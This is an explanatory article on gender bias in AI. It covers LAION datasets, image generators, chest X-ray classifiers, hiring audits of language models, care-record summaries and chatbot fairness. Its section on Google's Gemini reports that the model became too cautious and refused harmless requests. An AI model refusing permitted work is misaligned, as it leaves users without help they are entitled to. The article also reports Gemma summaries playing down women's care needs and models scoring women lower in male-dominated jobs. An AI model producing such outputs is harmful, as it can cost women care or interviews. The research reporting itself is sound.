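The stricter edition probably contains fewer of the pictures criticized in the 2021 audit. But its filter relies on each picture's score, so an abusive caption beside a harmless picture can remain. LAION published no count of women and men before and after the filtering, and did nothing to change how often women appear with particular jobs.

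The revision also came too late for models already trained on the old data. Thiel said the next step was to withdraw those models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway ML removed one older version of Stable Diffusion that week. A dataset developer can ask others to delete their copies, as LAION did, but cannot withdraw a model that someone else has trained.

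### What a datasheet can reveal

LAION warned its users about gender bias from the start, in a document called a datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with one, as electronic components do. A datasheet records why and how the developer collected the data, what it contains and which uses the developer recommends.

In its 59-question datasheet for LAION-5B, LAION disclosed the CLIP cut-offs, named its sponsors and acknowledged that the people pictured might not have agreed to the publication of their images. It wrote that the data mirror society's biases, giving "correlation between gender and jobs" as an example. It also wrote that nobody should use the dataset to make decisions about people, and that no model trained on it "as is" should go into production.

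A developer who read this would know that a bias existed, but not how large it was or which jobs it affected. LAION had not labelled anyone's gender, so it had no figures to give. A datasheet can only include what its author has measured or noticed, and users can ignore the advice. Stability AI, one of the sponsors, released Stable Diffusion to the public in the same year. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) proposes automated checks that require each entry about a dataset to cite the supporting passage in its documentation. Such checks could expose unsupported claims, but someone would still have to examine the pictures to find out how many women are in them.

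### Counting the people in LAION-400M

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in the collection by gender. They ran a program that draws a box around every person it detects, and discarded boxes too small to judge. This left about 200 million boxes in 108 million images. Three AI models then labelled a sample of three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers selected 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed, used most of them to train a classifier, and used it to label the rest of the collection.

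Two people checked 648 of the results. They found no women labelled as men or men labelled as women, but the classifier sometimes assigned a gender, often from clothing, when they thought the person's gender was unclear from the picture. The labels record how a person looks, not how they identify. To limit misuse, Girrbach and colleagues share the gender labels only on request.

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% women, so women made up 45% of the people with a clear label. That is far more than the 21% that Stranisci and Hardmeier found among named people in Common Crawl's text, though the methods differ. Some associations in LAION-400M were unfavourable to men. Men appeared with crime-related words 57% more often than expected from their share of the pictures, and 33% of the non-neutral captions for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% for women.

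The researchers then compared the data with the models. For each of about 2,300 words for social roles and occupations, such as "sailor", they calculated the share of women in the pictures whose captions contained the word, leaving out pictures that showed both sexes or nobody identifiable. They had two early versions of Stable Diffusion draw a picture for each word, using prompts such as "a picture of a sailor", and calculated the share of women again. For CLIP, they measured whether each word was closer to pictures of women or of men.

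A linear model based only on the shares in the data accounted for 63% to 64% of the variation in Stable Diffusion's output. For CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, the figure was 57% to 71% in the main test, depending on the pictures used. Girrbach and colleagues sum this up as 60–70% of the gender bias.

The percentage describes how well the data predict differences between words, not how much of the shortage of women in any one occupation comes from the data. Suppose women make up 20%, 50% and 80% of the training pictures for three jobs, and 10%, 40% and 70% of the generated ones. The formula would predict 100% of the variation, even though women's share fell by 10 percentage points in every job. The study is a comparison, not an experiment, because nobody retrained the models on altered data. Still, it shows that a dataset developer who counts women and men by occupation can predict fairly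 well which words will produce mostly men.

### When captions make bias look amplified

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) tests whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the gender bias in its training data. It compares the model's pictures of people in 62 occupations with training pictures whose captions name the same occupations. Its measure of amplification is |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|, where *T* is the percentage of women in the training pictures and *G* the percentage in the generated ones. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% of those in the generated ones, so the amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points.

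But many captions state the person's gender, and the prompts did not. Caption writers mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Among mechanics, 68% of captions for women stated their gender, compared with 30% for men. Among engineers, women made up 40% of the pictures whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of those whose captions did not. The prompt "a photo of the face of an engineer" does not mention gender either, and amplification is zero when measured against the pictures whose captions also leave it out.

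Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions progressively closer to the prompts. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 the results were:

| Training pictures used for the comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| The most similar captions without gender words | 4.35 points |
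| Original captions, also used as the prompts | 0.68 points |

The last figure is low partly because many of those captions specified which gender to draw. For captions without gender words, it was 2.05 points. Some amplification remains unexplained, but most of the original figure came from comparing different kinds of text. Girrbach and colleagues also counted captions that state a gender, so the same mismatch may account for some of the variation their formula did not explain.

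This doesn't help a user who asks for an engineer and gets a woman one time in ten, but it does suggest another remedy. If a developer removed gender words from the captions of engineers, 25% of the pictures captioned only "engineer" would show women, instead of 10%, and the model might generate more women without training on any new pictures. Seshadri and colleagues suggested rewriting captions to resemble real prompts but did not test this. The wording of the prompt also matters, since "a portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men and "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

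### A safety filter that removed women

Filtering out sexual pictures, as LAION did for its stricter edition, can create a new imbalance. The filters for DALL·E 2 removed pictures with "woman" in the caption more often than those with "man". OpenAI had set the filters to catch nearly every picture that broke its rules, even if they also caught many harmless ones. They removed about 5% of the data, and most of those pictures did not break the rules.

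Filtering had a large effect on pictures of CEOs, although the overall change in the captions looks small. If "woman" and "man" had each occurred 100 times, 86 and 94 would remain after filtering, and the share of "woman" would fall from 50% to 48%. Because an average over all captions can miss a larger loss in particular contexts, a developer should also count women within occupations and test the trained model.

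OpenAI explained its remedy, reweighting, with the example of an image collection that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cat images and 75% of the dog images, two-thirds of the remaining images show cats. Counting every remaining dog image twice in training restores the balance.

Real pictures do not fall neatly into two groups, so OpenAI used a classifier to set the weights and deliberately kept it simple. A classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give every remaining picture the same weight, because all of them had passed the filter. A simpler one detects only that certain kinds of picture have become rarer, and gives those more weight.

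Weighting makes the remaining pictures of women count for more, but it cannot restore the variety lost when the filter removed the others. It also requires the unfiltered data, which anyone who filters LAION-5B with LAION's own scores has, but a firm that receives only a filtered collection lacks.

### Google's correction in the finished service

A company can also leave the data alone and adjust what the finished service produces. Google tried this in February 2024, when it gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate pictures of people, using an image model called Imagen 2. It suspended that ability three weeks later. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a Google senior vice president gave two reasons. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as some historical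 scenes. The model had also become too cautious over time and refused harmless requests.

Raghavan discussed ethnicity "or any other characteristic" without singling out gender, but a correction for gender can fail in the same way. A rule that makes half of the people in an image women would suit a request for "a group of engineers" but would misrepresent "the crew of Apollo 11", who were all men. The service therefore has to check whether a request leaves gender open before it changes anything.

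Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing. Google had released a correction without enough tests of the cases in which it should have had no effect. However, it could switch the feature off for everyone at once, which LAION could not do with the models trained on its data, so the episode does not show that correcting a service is always a mistake.

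### Image generators in 2026

More recent models have not solved the problem. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) tested four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, with 8,000 pictures in all. Men appeared in 76.4% of them, and in 57.6% of those for occupations that women have historically dominated. Women's share of the pictures averaged 20 to 46 percentage points below their share of the US workforce, depending on the model. The bias did not fall steadily from one generation to the next. SDXL, one of the most widely used versions, was more biased than both an older and a newer one. In a preliminary comparison, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 was less biased on four of five occupations.

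These figures compare the images with the workforce, so they cannot show whether the models amplified the bias in their training data. They also count only who appears. *Strike a POSE* (2026) examined what people are doing in images from four generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. Its examples show the man working while the woman in the same job poses or smiles at the camera, even when she is a receptionist or a vet. Generators build an image in many small steps, and the paper's remedy adjusts the early ones, when the layout takes shape. The man and the woman then share one working scene, and each keeps the requested gender.

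A service that simply adds more women could therefore add more women shown posing. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, similarly objects that such corrections can change the visible proportions without anyone examining what the model treats as a typical person. Outsiders can count and compare the pictures from commercial generators like these two, but without the training data they cannot repeat what Girrbach and colleagues did with LAION.

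## Chest X-rays: varying the share of women in the training set

Girrbach and colleagues compared image generators with their training data but did not retrain the generators. Retraining is easier with the smaller models used to detect disease in medical images. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained such models on chest X-rays, changed only the share of women in the training set, and measured how well each model did on women and on men.

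The researchers mainly used ChestX-ray14, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. A program had labelled each image for 14 conditions, including pneumonia and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), based on the radiologists' reports. Men account for 56.5% of the images. The researchers repeated the work on CheXpert, a Stanford University collection of 224,316 images, about 60% of which are of men.

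### What the experiment isolates

The training sets were all the same size and had 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women. Larrazabal and colleagues balanced the images so that women and men had equal numbers of cases of each disease. They ran the experiment on 20 random splits of the data and tested the models on women and men separately. Most of the reported results come from a neural network called DenseNet-121. Two other designs, ResNet and Inception-v3, showed the same pattern.

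The measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen image with a disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, the score above which a hospital treats an image as positive.

Models trained only on men did worse on women than models trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. Average accuracy for women across the diseases was significantly lower when women made up 25% of the training set than when they made up 50%, and the same was true for men. Raising either sex's share above half brought that sex no significant gain, so the balanced set was the best choice for both. The paper plots the size of these drops, but its text gives only their direction and statistical significance.

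This design supports a causal claim because the models differed only in whose images they were trained on, and all were tested on the same patients. If women's X-rays are harder to read, they are equally hard for every model, so that difficulty cannot explain why one model did worse on them than another.

Comparing a finished product's results for women and men cannot rule out such explanations. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) examined Sybil, a model that estimates lung-cancer risk from CT scans. Sybil performed better for women, although its training data were 58% male. The imbalance may still have lowered its accuracy for women while something else lowered it further for men. To find out, a researcher would have to train a second version of Sybil on a different mix of patients.

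The X-ray experiment shows that the share of women in the training set affects a model's accuracy on women, but it does not show that equal shares produce equal accuracy. In some of Larrazabal and colleagues' results, a model did poorly on one sex even after training only on patients of that sex.

### Anatomy or the dataset

One possible reason is anatomical. Breast tissue casts a shadow over the lower lungs, which makes women's X-rays harder to interpret even for radiologists, according to *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024). If this caused the gap, adding more women to the training data would not close it.

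Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues tested this explanation on the same two collections in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023). Because some patients had dozens of X-rays, they used only one image per patient, choosing one that showed the disease where possible. They trained models on sets with no women, half women or only women, and tested every model on equal numbers of women and men.

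The share of women in the training set affected performance, strongly for some diseases, but it did not explain every gap between men and women. For pneumothorax, models trained and tested on the NIH data did better on men whatever the share of women in training, while those trained and tested on CheXpert did better on women. Breast tissue should have a similar effect in both collections, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of these gaps.

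Weng and colleagues also cut off the lower two-fifths of every image to remove the breasts. Accuracy fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap remained. This is weaker evidence than the reversal between collections, because the cut also removes part of the lungs. For pneumothorax, they also trained models on one collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only with NIH test images, whichever collection the models were trained on. Something in the NIH images or their labels therefore seems to produce the gap, though the researchers could not identify it.

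### Wrong labels and shortcuts

The labels may be at fault, because they come from a program that can misread radiology reports. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), a radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the program had labelled "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR, another public collection, and found the label correct for only 64.1% of them. Such errors distort testing as well as training, because a model that finds a disease the program missed is marked wrong. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) argues that researchers who use data like these cannot tell a biased algorithm from a biased dataset.

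Errors can also start before anyone writes a report, when doctors test one group less often than another. Suppose 100 women and 100 men have a disease, and doctors test 60 of the women and 90 of the men. If the records count untested people as healthy, 40 sick women and 10 sick men are mislabeled. Adding more women tested at the same rate would not lower the share of sick women who are mislabeled. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) shows, in theory and in simulations, that undertesting can make a model less accurate for one group, though not if the groups have identical patterns of risk.

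Even with correct labels, a model may learn a shortcut, a feature that often appears with the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. Doctors often treat pneumothorax with a drain, a tube that removes air from the chest and is visible on later X-rays. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models for both the NIH and CheXpert data were more likely to rate patients without a drain as healthy, and did worse on people who had pneumothorax but no drain, who may still be waiting for a diagnosis. If women with pneumothorax are less likely than men to have a drain, the model will miss the condition more often in women. Adding more X-rays of women would not change that if the same proportion of them had drains.

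A model can learn to use sex as a shortcut for diagnosis when a disease is more common in one sex in the training data. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* tested this with 147 people, using photoacoustic imaging rather than X-rays to detect narrowed arteries in the calf. In some training sets, women and men had the disease equally often. In others, it was two or five times as common in men, or only men had it. When models were trained on the uneven sets, their AUC on a balanced test fell by up to 0.21, and the difference in underdiagnosis between the sexes grew as the training set became more uneven. A dataset can therefore be half women and still produce a biased model if most of the sick people in it are men. Larrazabal and colleagues had avoided this problem by matching the number of cases.

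A model that can recognise a patient's sex does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied Rad-DINO, a general model for chest X-rays. A simple classifier could identify a patient's sex from Rad-DINO's output almost perfectly (AUC 0.997). The researchers then built disease classifiers on Rad-DINO in several ways. The classifiers that encoded sex or race more strongly did not have larger performance gaps between groups, and greater accuracy did not reliably come with smaller gaps.

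### Medical imaging models in 2026

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compares 117 chest X-ray classifiers, built on nine public image models to detect 13 findings. It tests for sex differences in AUC and in the false positive rate (the share of images without the finding that are wrongly flagged as having it). Some image collections have labels for only some of the findings, so the number of classifiers tested varies by collection.

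| Collection | Classifiers tested | Significant sex difference in AUC | Significant sex difference in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 117 | 0 | 93 |
| CheXpert | 117 | 0 | 55 |
| PadChest | 54 | 8 | 46 |
| VinDr-CXR | 90 | 0 | 36 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

Most classifiers ranked women's images about as well as men's, but at the threshold both sexes shared, many made different errors for women than for men. This happens when one sex gets higher scores overall. If a classifier flags every score of 50 or more and gives women five points more than men in the same condition, a healthy man who scores 47 is cleared, but a comparable woman scores 52 and gets a false alarm. The extra points also help the classifier catch more sick women. Lotfinia and colleagues found that in 102 of the 117 classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, the sex with fewer false alarms had more missed cases.

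Setting the threshold at 55 for women would remove the difference in this example, but adding more images of women might not. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers and hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model, though they did not test a correction. They also caution that a difference in AUC may exist even where it was not statistically significant. Averaged over the hospitals, a sex difference smaller than about 0.035 would typically not have reached significance. These results do not contradict the 2020 experiment, because women were not scarce in these collections and accounted for 44% of the test images.

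Some recent models are worse at distinguishing sick from healthy patients among women than among men. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026) trained a network to detect pneumonia and tested it on 1,000 X-rays, with 250 healthy and 250 sick patients of each sex. Its AUC was 0.882 for men and 0.837 for women, and it wrongly flagged 73 healthy women and 55 healthy men. Balancing the groups during training reduced the AUC gap from 0.045 to 0.027, but the improvement could be due to chance because the test was so small.

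Haupt and colleagues then combined balancing with a method that discourages a network from relying on features that reveal sex. False alarms became more equal, at 69 for women and 63 for men. But the network now detected 215 of the men's pneumonia cases and 201 of the women's, compared with 205 and 200 before. The wider gap in detection could also be due to chance, but a developer who checked only false alarms would have missed it.

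*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* tested three general-purpose chatbots, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. It found mostly modest differences between the sexes and concluded that none of the three was suitable for reading X-rays without a doctor.

### When more women's records would help

Adding women's images is most likely to close a gap when the dataset contains few women and their labels are as accurate as men's. Before paying for more data, a developer can check whether it would help by training the model on progressively more of the women's images already available. If accuracy on women is still rising once all of those images are in use, more should help. If it has levelled off, the developer should instead look at the labels, possible shortcuts the model has learned, and the decision threshold.

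*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a tool that helps a developer decide whether to collect equal numbers of X-rays from two groups or concentrate on one. It does this using 1,024 X-rays, 3% of the available data. The researchers tested it on Black and white patients, not on women and men.

Larrazabal and colleagues kept the total number of images constant, so their experiment does not show whether women would benefit if a developer balanced a dataset by discarding men's records. Dropping 6,000 men from a set of 8,000 men and 2,000 women would balance it, but the model would then learn from 4,000 images instead of 10,000, with no additional images of women.

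A developer can check how well a remedy works for each sex only if the dataset records patients' sex. Larrazabal and colleagues complained in 2020 that most public imaging datasets did not.

### The STANDING Together recommendations

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents 29 recommendations from STANDING Together, an international project on health data. Eighteen are for people who create and publish datasets, and 11 are for people who use them to develop or test AI.

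Publishers should explain in plain language where the data came from, which groups it includes and which are missing. They should state how they recorded sex and other attributes, preferably from patients' own reports, and whether more information is missing for some groups than for others. They should explain who or what produced the labels and which labels are at high risk of bias. If a program labelled the X-rays, the publisher would have to disclose that and any known bias in the labels. Many of these items build on datasheets.

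Alderman and colleagues recommend that, before testing a product, users identify the groups it might serve badly. Users should then report its performance for each group, with the statistical uncertainty, and look for gaps in groups they had not thought of. If they set different thresholds for women and men, they should disclose this and explain why. Alderman and colleagues neither endorse nor reject such adjustments, because research on them is unsettled. When users find a gap, they should describe the clinical risk and plan how to monitor and reduce it. None of the recommendations sets a minimum share of women.

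Under the recommendations, publishers should disclose group totals instead of information about individuals if that information could identify or endanger them. From a total, a model builder could learn, for example, that 40% of the patients are women, but could not compare the model's errors on women and men.

Patients and members of the public took part throughout the project, which ran from December 2021 to November 2023. Two patients were co-investigators. A committee of 12 public members met every three months and drew on experience of health inequality to advise on the content, scope and wording. Members of the public also voted on the draft items in three online rounds, making up 15.6% of participants on average. The first round had 194 participants and the last, on a single late proposal, had 71. Participants removed no items in these rounds. At a two-day meeting in Birmingham in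 June 2023, 26 people, including three from the public committee, debated and voted on every item, removing three and adding one.

More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed in some way, but Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that working mainly online and in English excluded others. The recommendations are voluntary unless a funder or regulator requires them. Publishers and users who cannot meet a recommendation are asked to document the omission, explain it and treat it as a possible source of harm.

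## Changing only the gender: job applications, care records and chatbot users

Researchers can check a chest X-ray model's answer against a diagnosis, but they have no equivalent standard for a résumé score or a summary of someone's care needs. A gender-swap test doesn't need one, because it compares a system's outputs for inputs that differ only in gender. Gender is then the cause of any consistent gap between the outputs.

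Social scientists first used the method on people, in correspondence experiments that sent employers fictitious applications under different names. *Auditing the Use of Language Models* (2024) proposes the same method for language models, because regulations on algorithmic bias increasingly call for audits but give little guidance on how to do them.

### How to run the test

The tester copies a realistic application and changes the first name and pronouns in the copy. In this invented example, a system gives two applicants for an electrician's job scores from 0 to 100.

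| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Emma Clarke has six years' experience as an electrician. She led a team of four. | James Clarke has six years' experience as an electrician. He led a team of four. |
| Scores in four runs | 74, 77, 73, 76 | 78, 77, 80, 77 |
| Average score | 75 | 78 |

Each run takes place in a new session so that the system cannot compare the two versions. The tester repeats the runs because the same text can get different scores. With a single run of each version, the tester could have found no gap (77 and 77) or a gap of seven points (73 and 80). Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, reports that two commercial recruitment platforms also gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts.

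A third version that leaves gender out can show whether the system is lowering the woman's score or raising the man's. If "E. Clarke", with no pronouns, also scores 78, the system is marking the woman down. Elass (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, registered a plan for an experiment in which the model is told that the job seeker is a woman, told that the job seeker is a man, or not told the job seeker's gender.

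The tester repeats the procedure with many applications and names. Testing swapped pairs takes far fewer applications than comparing real women with real men. Suppose applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, mostly because their qualifications differ. The difference between the average scores of 200 women and 200 men then has a standard error of 1.5 points (√(15²/200 + 15²/200)), so a true gap of two points could easily go unnoticed. In a swapped pair, the qualifications are identical. If one application's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of only five points, 200 pairs give a standard error of 0.5 points, provided the effect of gender is similar in every application.

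Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* describes an audit of language models by Wharton School researchers. They first calculated the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by another's and which New York City's audit law also uses, but the results were too imprecise to support strong conclusions. They then changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts, and found subtle differences.

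### What a name gives away

A first name signals more than gender. Emma and James might both suggest white, middle-class applicants, but comparing Emily with Jamal would change the apparent ethnicity too. Names also hint at age because they go in and out of fashion. Testers can reduce the problem by using many names, matched for ethnicity, class and generation, and by checking whether the result depends on a few of them.

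Even when the names in each pair are matched for ethnicity, tests need to include pairs from more than one ethnic group. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes a simulation of résumé screening in which some systems discriminated by gender and race, especially against Black men. A test that used only names common among white Americans would have missed the bias against Black men. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) concludes from a study of five language models that employers need to examine gender and race together.

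The tester can instead write "gender: female" at the top of the application. This avoids the ambiguity of names, but many real résumés don't include such a line, and a model may respond to it differently than to a name.

Neither version of the test changes the rest of the text. Amazon's recruiting models favoured verbs typical of male applicants, and a tester who swapped only the names would have left those verbs in both copies. The two scores would have matched, and the models would have appeared neutral. Some details, such as a degree from a women's college or a hospital record of a hysterectomy, make no sense in the man's version, so the tester has to drop them or find rough equivalents.

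### A near-zero average made of opposite gaps

In November 2026 the journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Automating inequality?*, a study that Bocconi University in Milan publicised under the headline "Even AI Thinks It's a Man's Job". The researchers had language models both write and judge résumés. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the study covered six models and 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, which works out at 60 for each model in each occupation. Antipov's article for the Russian site SecurityLab, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026), lists the models: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, xAI's Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek 3.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4.

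The differences began when the models wrote the résumés, from prompts that varied the applicant's gender at random and kept everything else the same. In women's résumés the models more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. The researchers then deleted names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and trained a separate program to identify from the remaining words whether each résumé was written for a woman or a man. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing if half of the résumés were for women.

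That figure applies to text that models wrote from sparse prompts, and real résumés may reveal less. When the researchers gave the models detailed information about a candidate's education and experience, the résumés for women and men became more alike. A model given few facts has to invent a typical applicant, which can introduce stereotypes. Stanford University (2025) describes work by other researchers in which ChatGPT's résumés presented women as younger and less experienced than men. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to suggest jobs for 24 invented Italian graduates under 35. It suggested similar jobs for women and men but used different adjectives to describe the candidates.

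In the next stage of the PNAS study, the models scored the résumés. The average gap between women and men across all occupations was close to zero. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold no more than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80%.

Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, thinks this could explain why earlier studies contradicted one another. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of experts' reactions, he points out that a system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. An advantage for women applying to be nursery teachers doesn't help a woman applying to be an electrician. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) also found gaps that differed by occupation when they tested more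 than 14,000 artificial Mexican CVs, changing only the name and gender.

Even a difference as small as 2.7% can matter, because employers often use scores to decide who gets through a first round. In the study's simulation of hiring, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass that round in occupations with less than 10% women. A small deduction can have this effect because it pushes some applicants near the cut-off below it. If 100 women apply, the cut-off is 80, and five of them would score 80 or 81 without any bias, taking two points off every woman's score removes those five from the shortlist without changing the result for the other 95.

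### Where the gap comes from

A woman's résumé could score lower because of how one model worded it or because another model gave it a lower score for being a woman's. Researchers can separate these two effects by labelling a résumé written for a woman as a man's, and vice versa. The scores below are invented.

| | Labelled as a woman's | Labelled as a man's |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé written for a woman | 76 | 77 |
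| Résumé written for a man | 77 | 78 |

The full gap is two points, from 76 to 78. Changing only the label accounts for one point, and changing only the wording accounts for the other. In the PNAS study, the models scored the same document differently when its label changed, and the wording that a model had chosen for a woman or a man also affected the score.

An employer controls only part of this. If applicants write their résumés with one company's chatbot and the employer scores those résumés with another's, neither company sees the combined effect. Hiding the label would remove the first point in the example but not the second.

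When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models also suggested salaries that were on average 1.6% lower for women than for men with comparable details, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps, the difference could reach about $186. Antipov says an applicant may take such a figure for an objective valuation and ask for less at interview. Carrasco Farré notes that the difference is well below the actual pay gap between women and men.

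When the prompt signalled gender through a name instead of stating it, five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 tended to do the opposite. An employer that tested GPT 5.4 only with prompts that state gender could therefore get the direction of its bias wrong for ordinary résumés.

Results can also change from one generation of models to the next. In December 2024, Elass, Gauthier and other Bocconi researchers (2024) presented what appears to be an earlier stage of the same project. They reported that leading models discriminated against women, and more so when models both wrote and screened the applications. The PNAS study tested six models, all released after that presentation, and found hardly any gap on average. The difference may reflect changes in the models, the experiment or both.

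The study used English text and the US labour market, and it did not follow real applicants. It shows that these models can treat identical qualifications differently, but it does not measure how many people have lost interviews as a result. The effect on real hiring depends on which products employers use, how much weight they give to the scores, and how much a model makes up beyond the details applicants provide.

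### A study that found a preference for women

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, found that all 22 language models he tested chose women more often than men. He gave each model a job description and two CVs suited to the profession, one with a woman's first name and one with a man's, and asked which candidate was better. He presented each pair again with the names swapped, so that a stronger CV could not favour either sex. Adding an explicit gender field increased the preference for women.

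When Rozado asked the models to rate each CV separately, women's average scores were only negligibly higher. The PNAS study also found almost no average gap when models scored one application at a time. A direct comparison can turn a tiny difference in scores into a large difference in who is chosen. If a model always rated the woman 80.1 and the man 80, the scores would be practically equal, but the model would pick her every time it had to choose.

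The form of the question may therefore explain much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Rozado found a preference for women across 70 professions, whereas the PNAS study found a disadvantage for them in male-dominated jobs. The two studies used different models and CVs and signalled gender differently. An employer can't tell from either study how its own product behaves. If the product ranks candidates against each other, a test that scores them separately may miss a bias that affects the rankings.

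Rozado also found that most of the models tended to pick the candidate listed first in the prompt. A tester who always listed the woman first would mistake this order effect for a preference for women. Presenting every pair in both orders cancels it out on average, but real applicants would still gain or lose depending on their place in the list.

A preference for women may itself be a side effect of efforts to prevent bias. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the researchers warned against treating their results as a "fairness fix", since the models' developers may have overcorrected in post-training. Similarly, post-training increased the number of women in OLMo's stories beyond what the fine-tuning data would suggest, but the consequences are milder there than in hiring, where an overcorrection can deny an applicant an interview.

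### Summaries of care records

Local councils in England assess older and disabled people's needs and arrange care for those who qualify. Social workers write long case notes, and some councils have adopted AI tools that produce or summarise them. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the real case notes of 617 older people in one London borough and created a version of each with the gender changed. Language models then summarised both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries, an average of 48 per person.

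Rickman compared the sentiment, wording and themes of summaries written by two models released in 2024, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, and two older ones from 2019. Gemma showed the largest differences between men and women. It used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men, and gave more space to their physical and mental health problems. In one pair of summaries based on the same notes, it described an 84-year-old man who lived alone as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, but described the woman as independent and able to look after herself despite her limitations.

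Councils allocate care according to need, so a summary that plays down a woman's difficulties could mean she receives less care. A tester who counted positive words might instead conclude that Gemma was biased in her favour, because her description sounds more flattering. A sentence that would be a compliment in a job reference can put someone at a disadvantage in a care assessment, so testers have to decide which differences matter in the setting where people will use the output.

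Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of Rickman's measures, so summarising care notes with a language model does not inevitably produce results like Gemma's. The comparison can't show why the two models differed, because their developers trained them on different data and by different methods.

Rickman did not test the AI tools that English councils use, although some newspapers reported the study as a finding about them. There was little public information about which models those tools contained. The study used the first generation of Google's Gemma model, and Google had released two more by the time the paper came out. A finished product may also add its own instructions and formatting, and a social worker may correct the summary before anyone relies on it. The study did not ask social workers to decide on care after reading the summaries, so it does not show that any woman received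 less care. The results do give councils reason to ask which model a tool contains and to test the tool itself.

### When the user's name changes the answer

In the tests so far, the model describes or judges somebody other than its user. Chatbots can also receive information about their users, who may give their names or let the service remember details from earlier conversations. OpenAI researchers use the term "first-person fairness" for a chatbot's fair treatment of its own users. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*.

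The researchers took requests like those people send to ChatGPT and generated answers to each one for users with different names, such as a typical woman's name and a typical man's name. They then used another language model to compare the answers and assess whether any difference reflected a harmful stereotype. This let them analyse patterns across a very large number of real conversations without people reading them. On gender, the model's assessments agreed with those of human raters more than 90% of the time.

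A user asked GPT-3.5, an older model, for simple projects for "ECE". It assumed early childhood education when the user was named "Jessica" and electrical and computer engineering when the user was named "William". Either reading would be reasonable on its own, so neither user could have known about the difference without seeing the other's answer.

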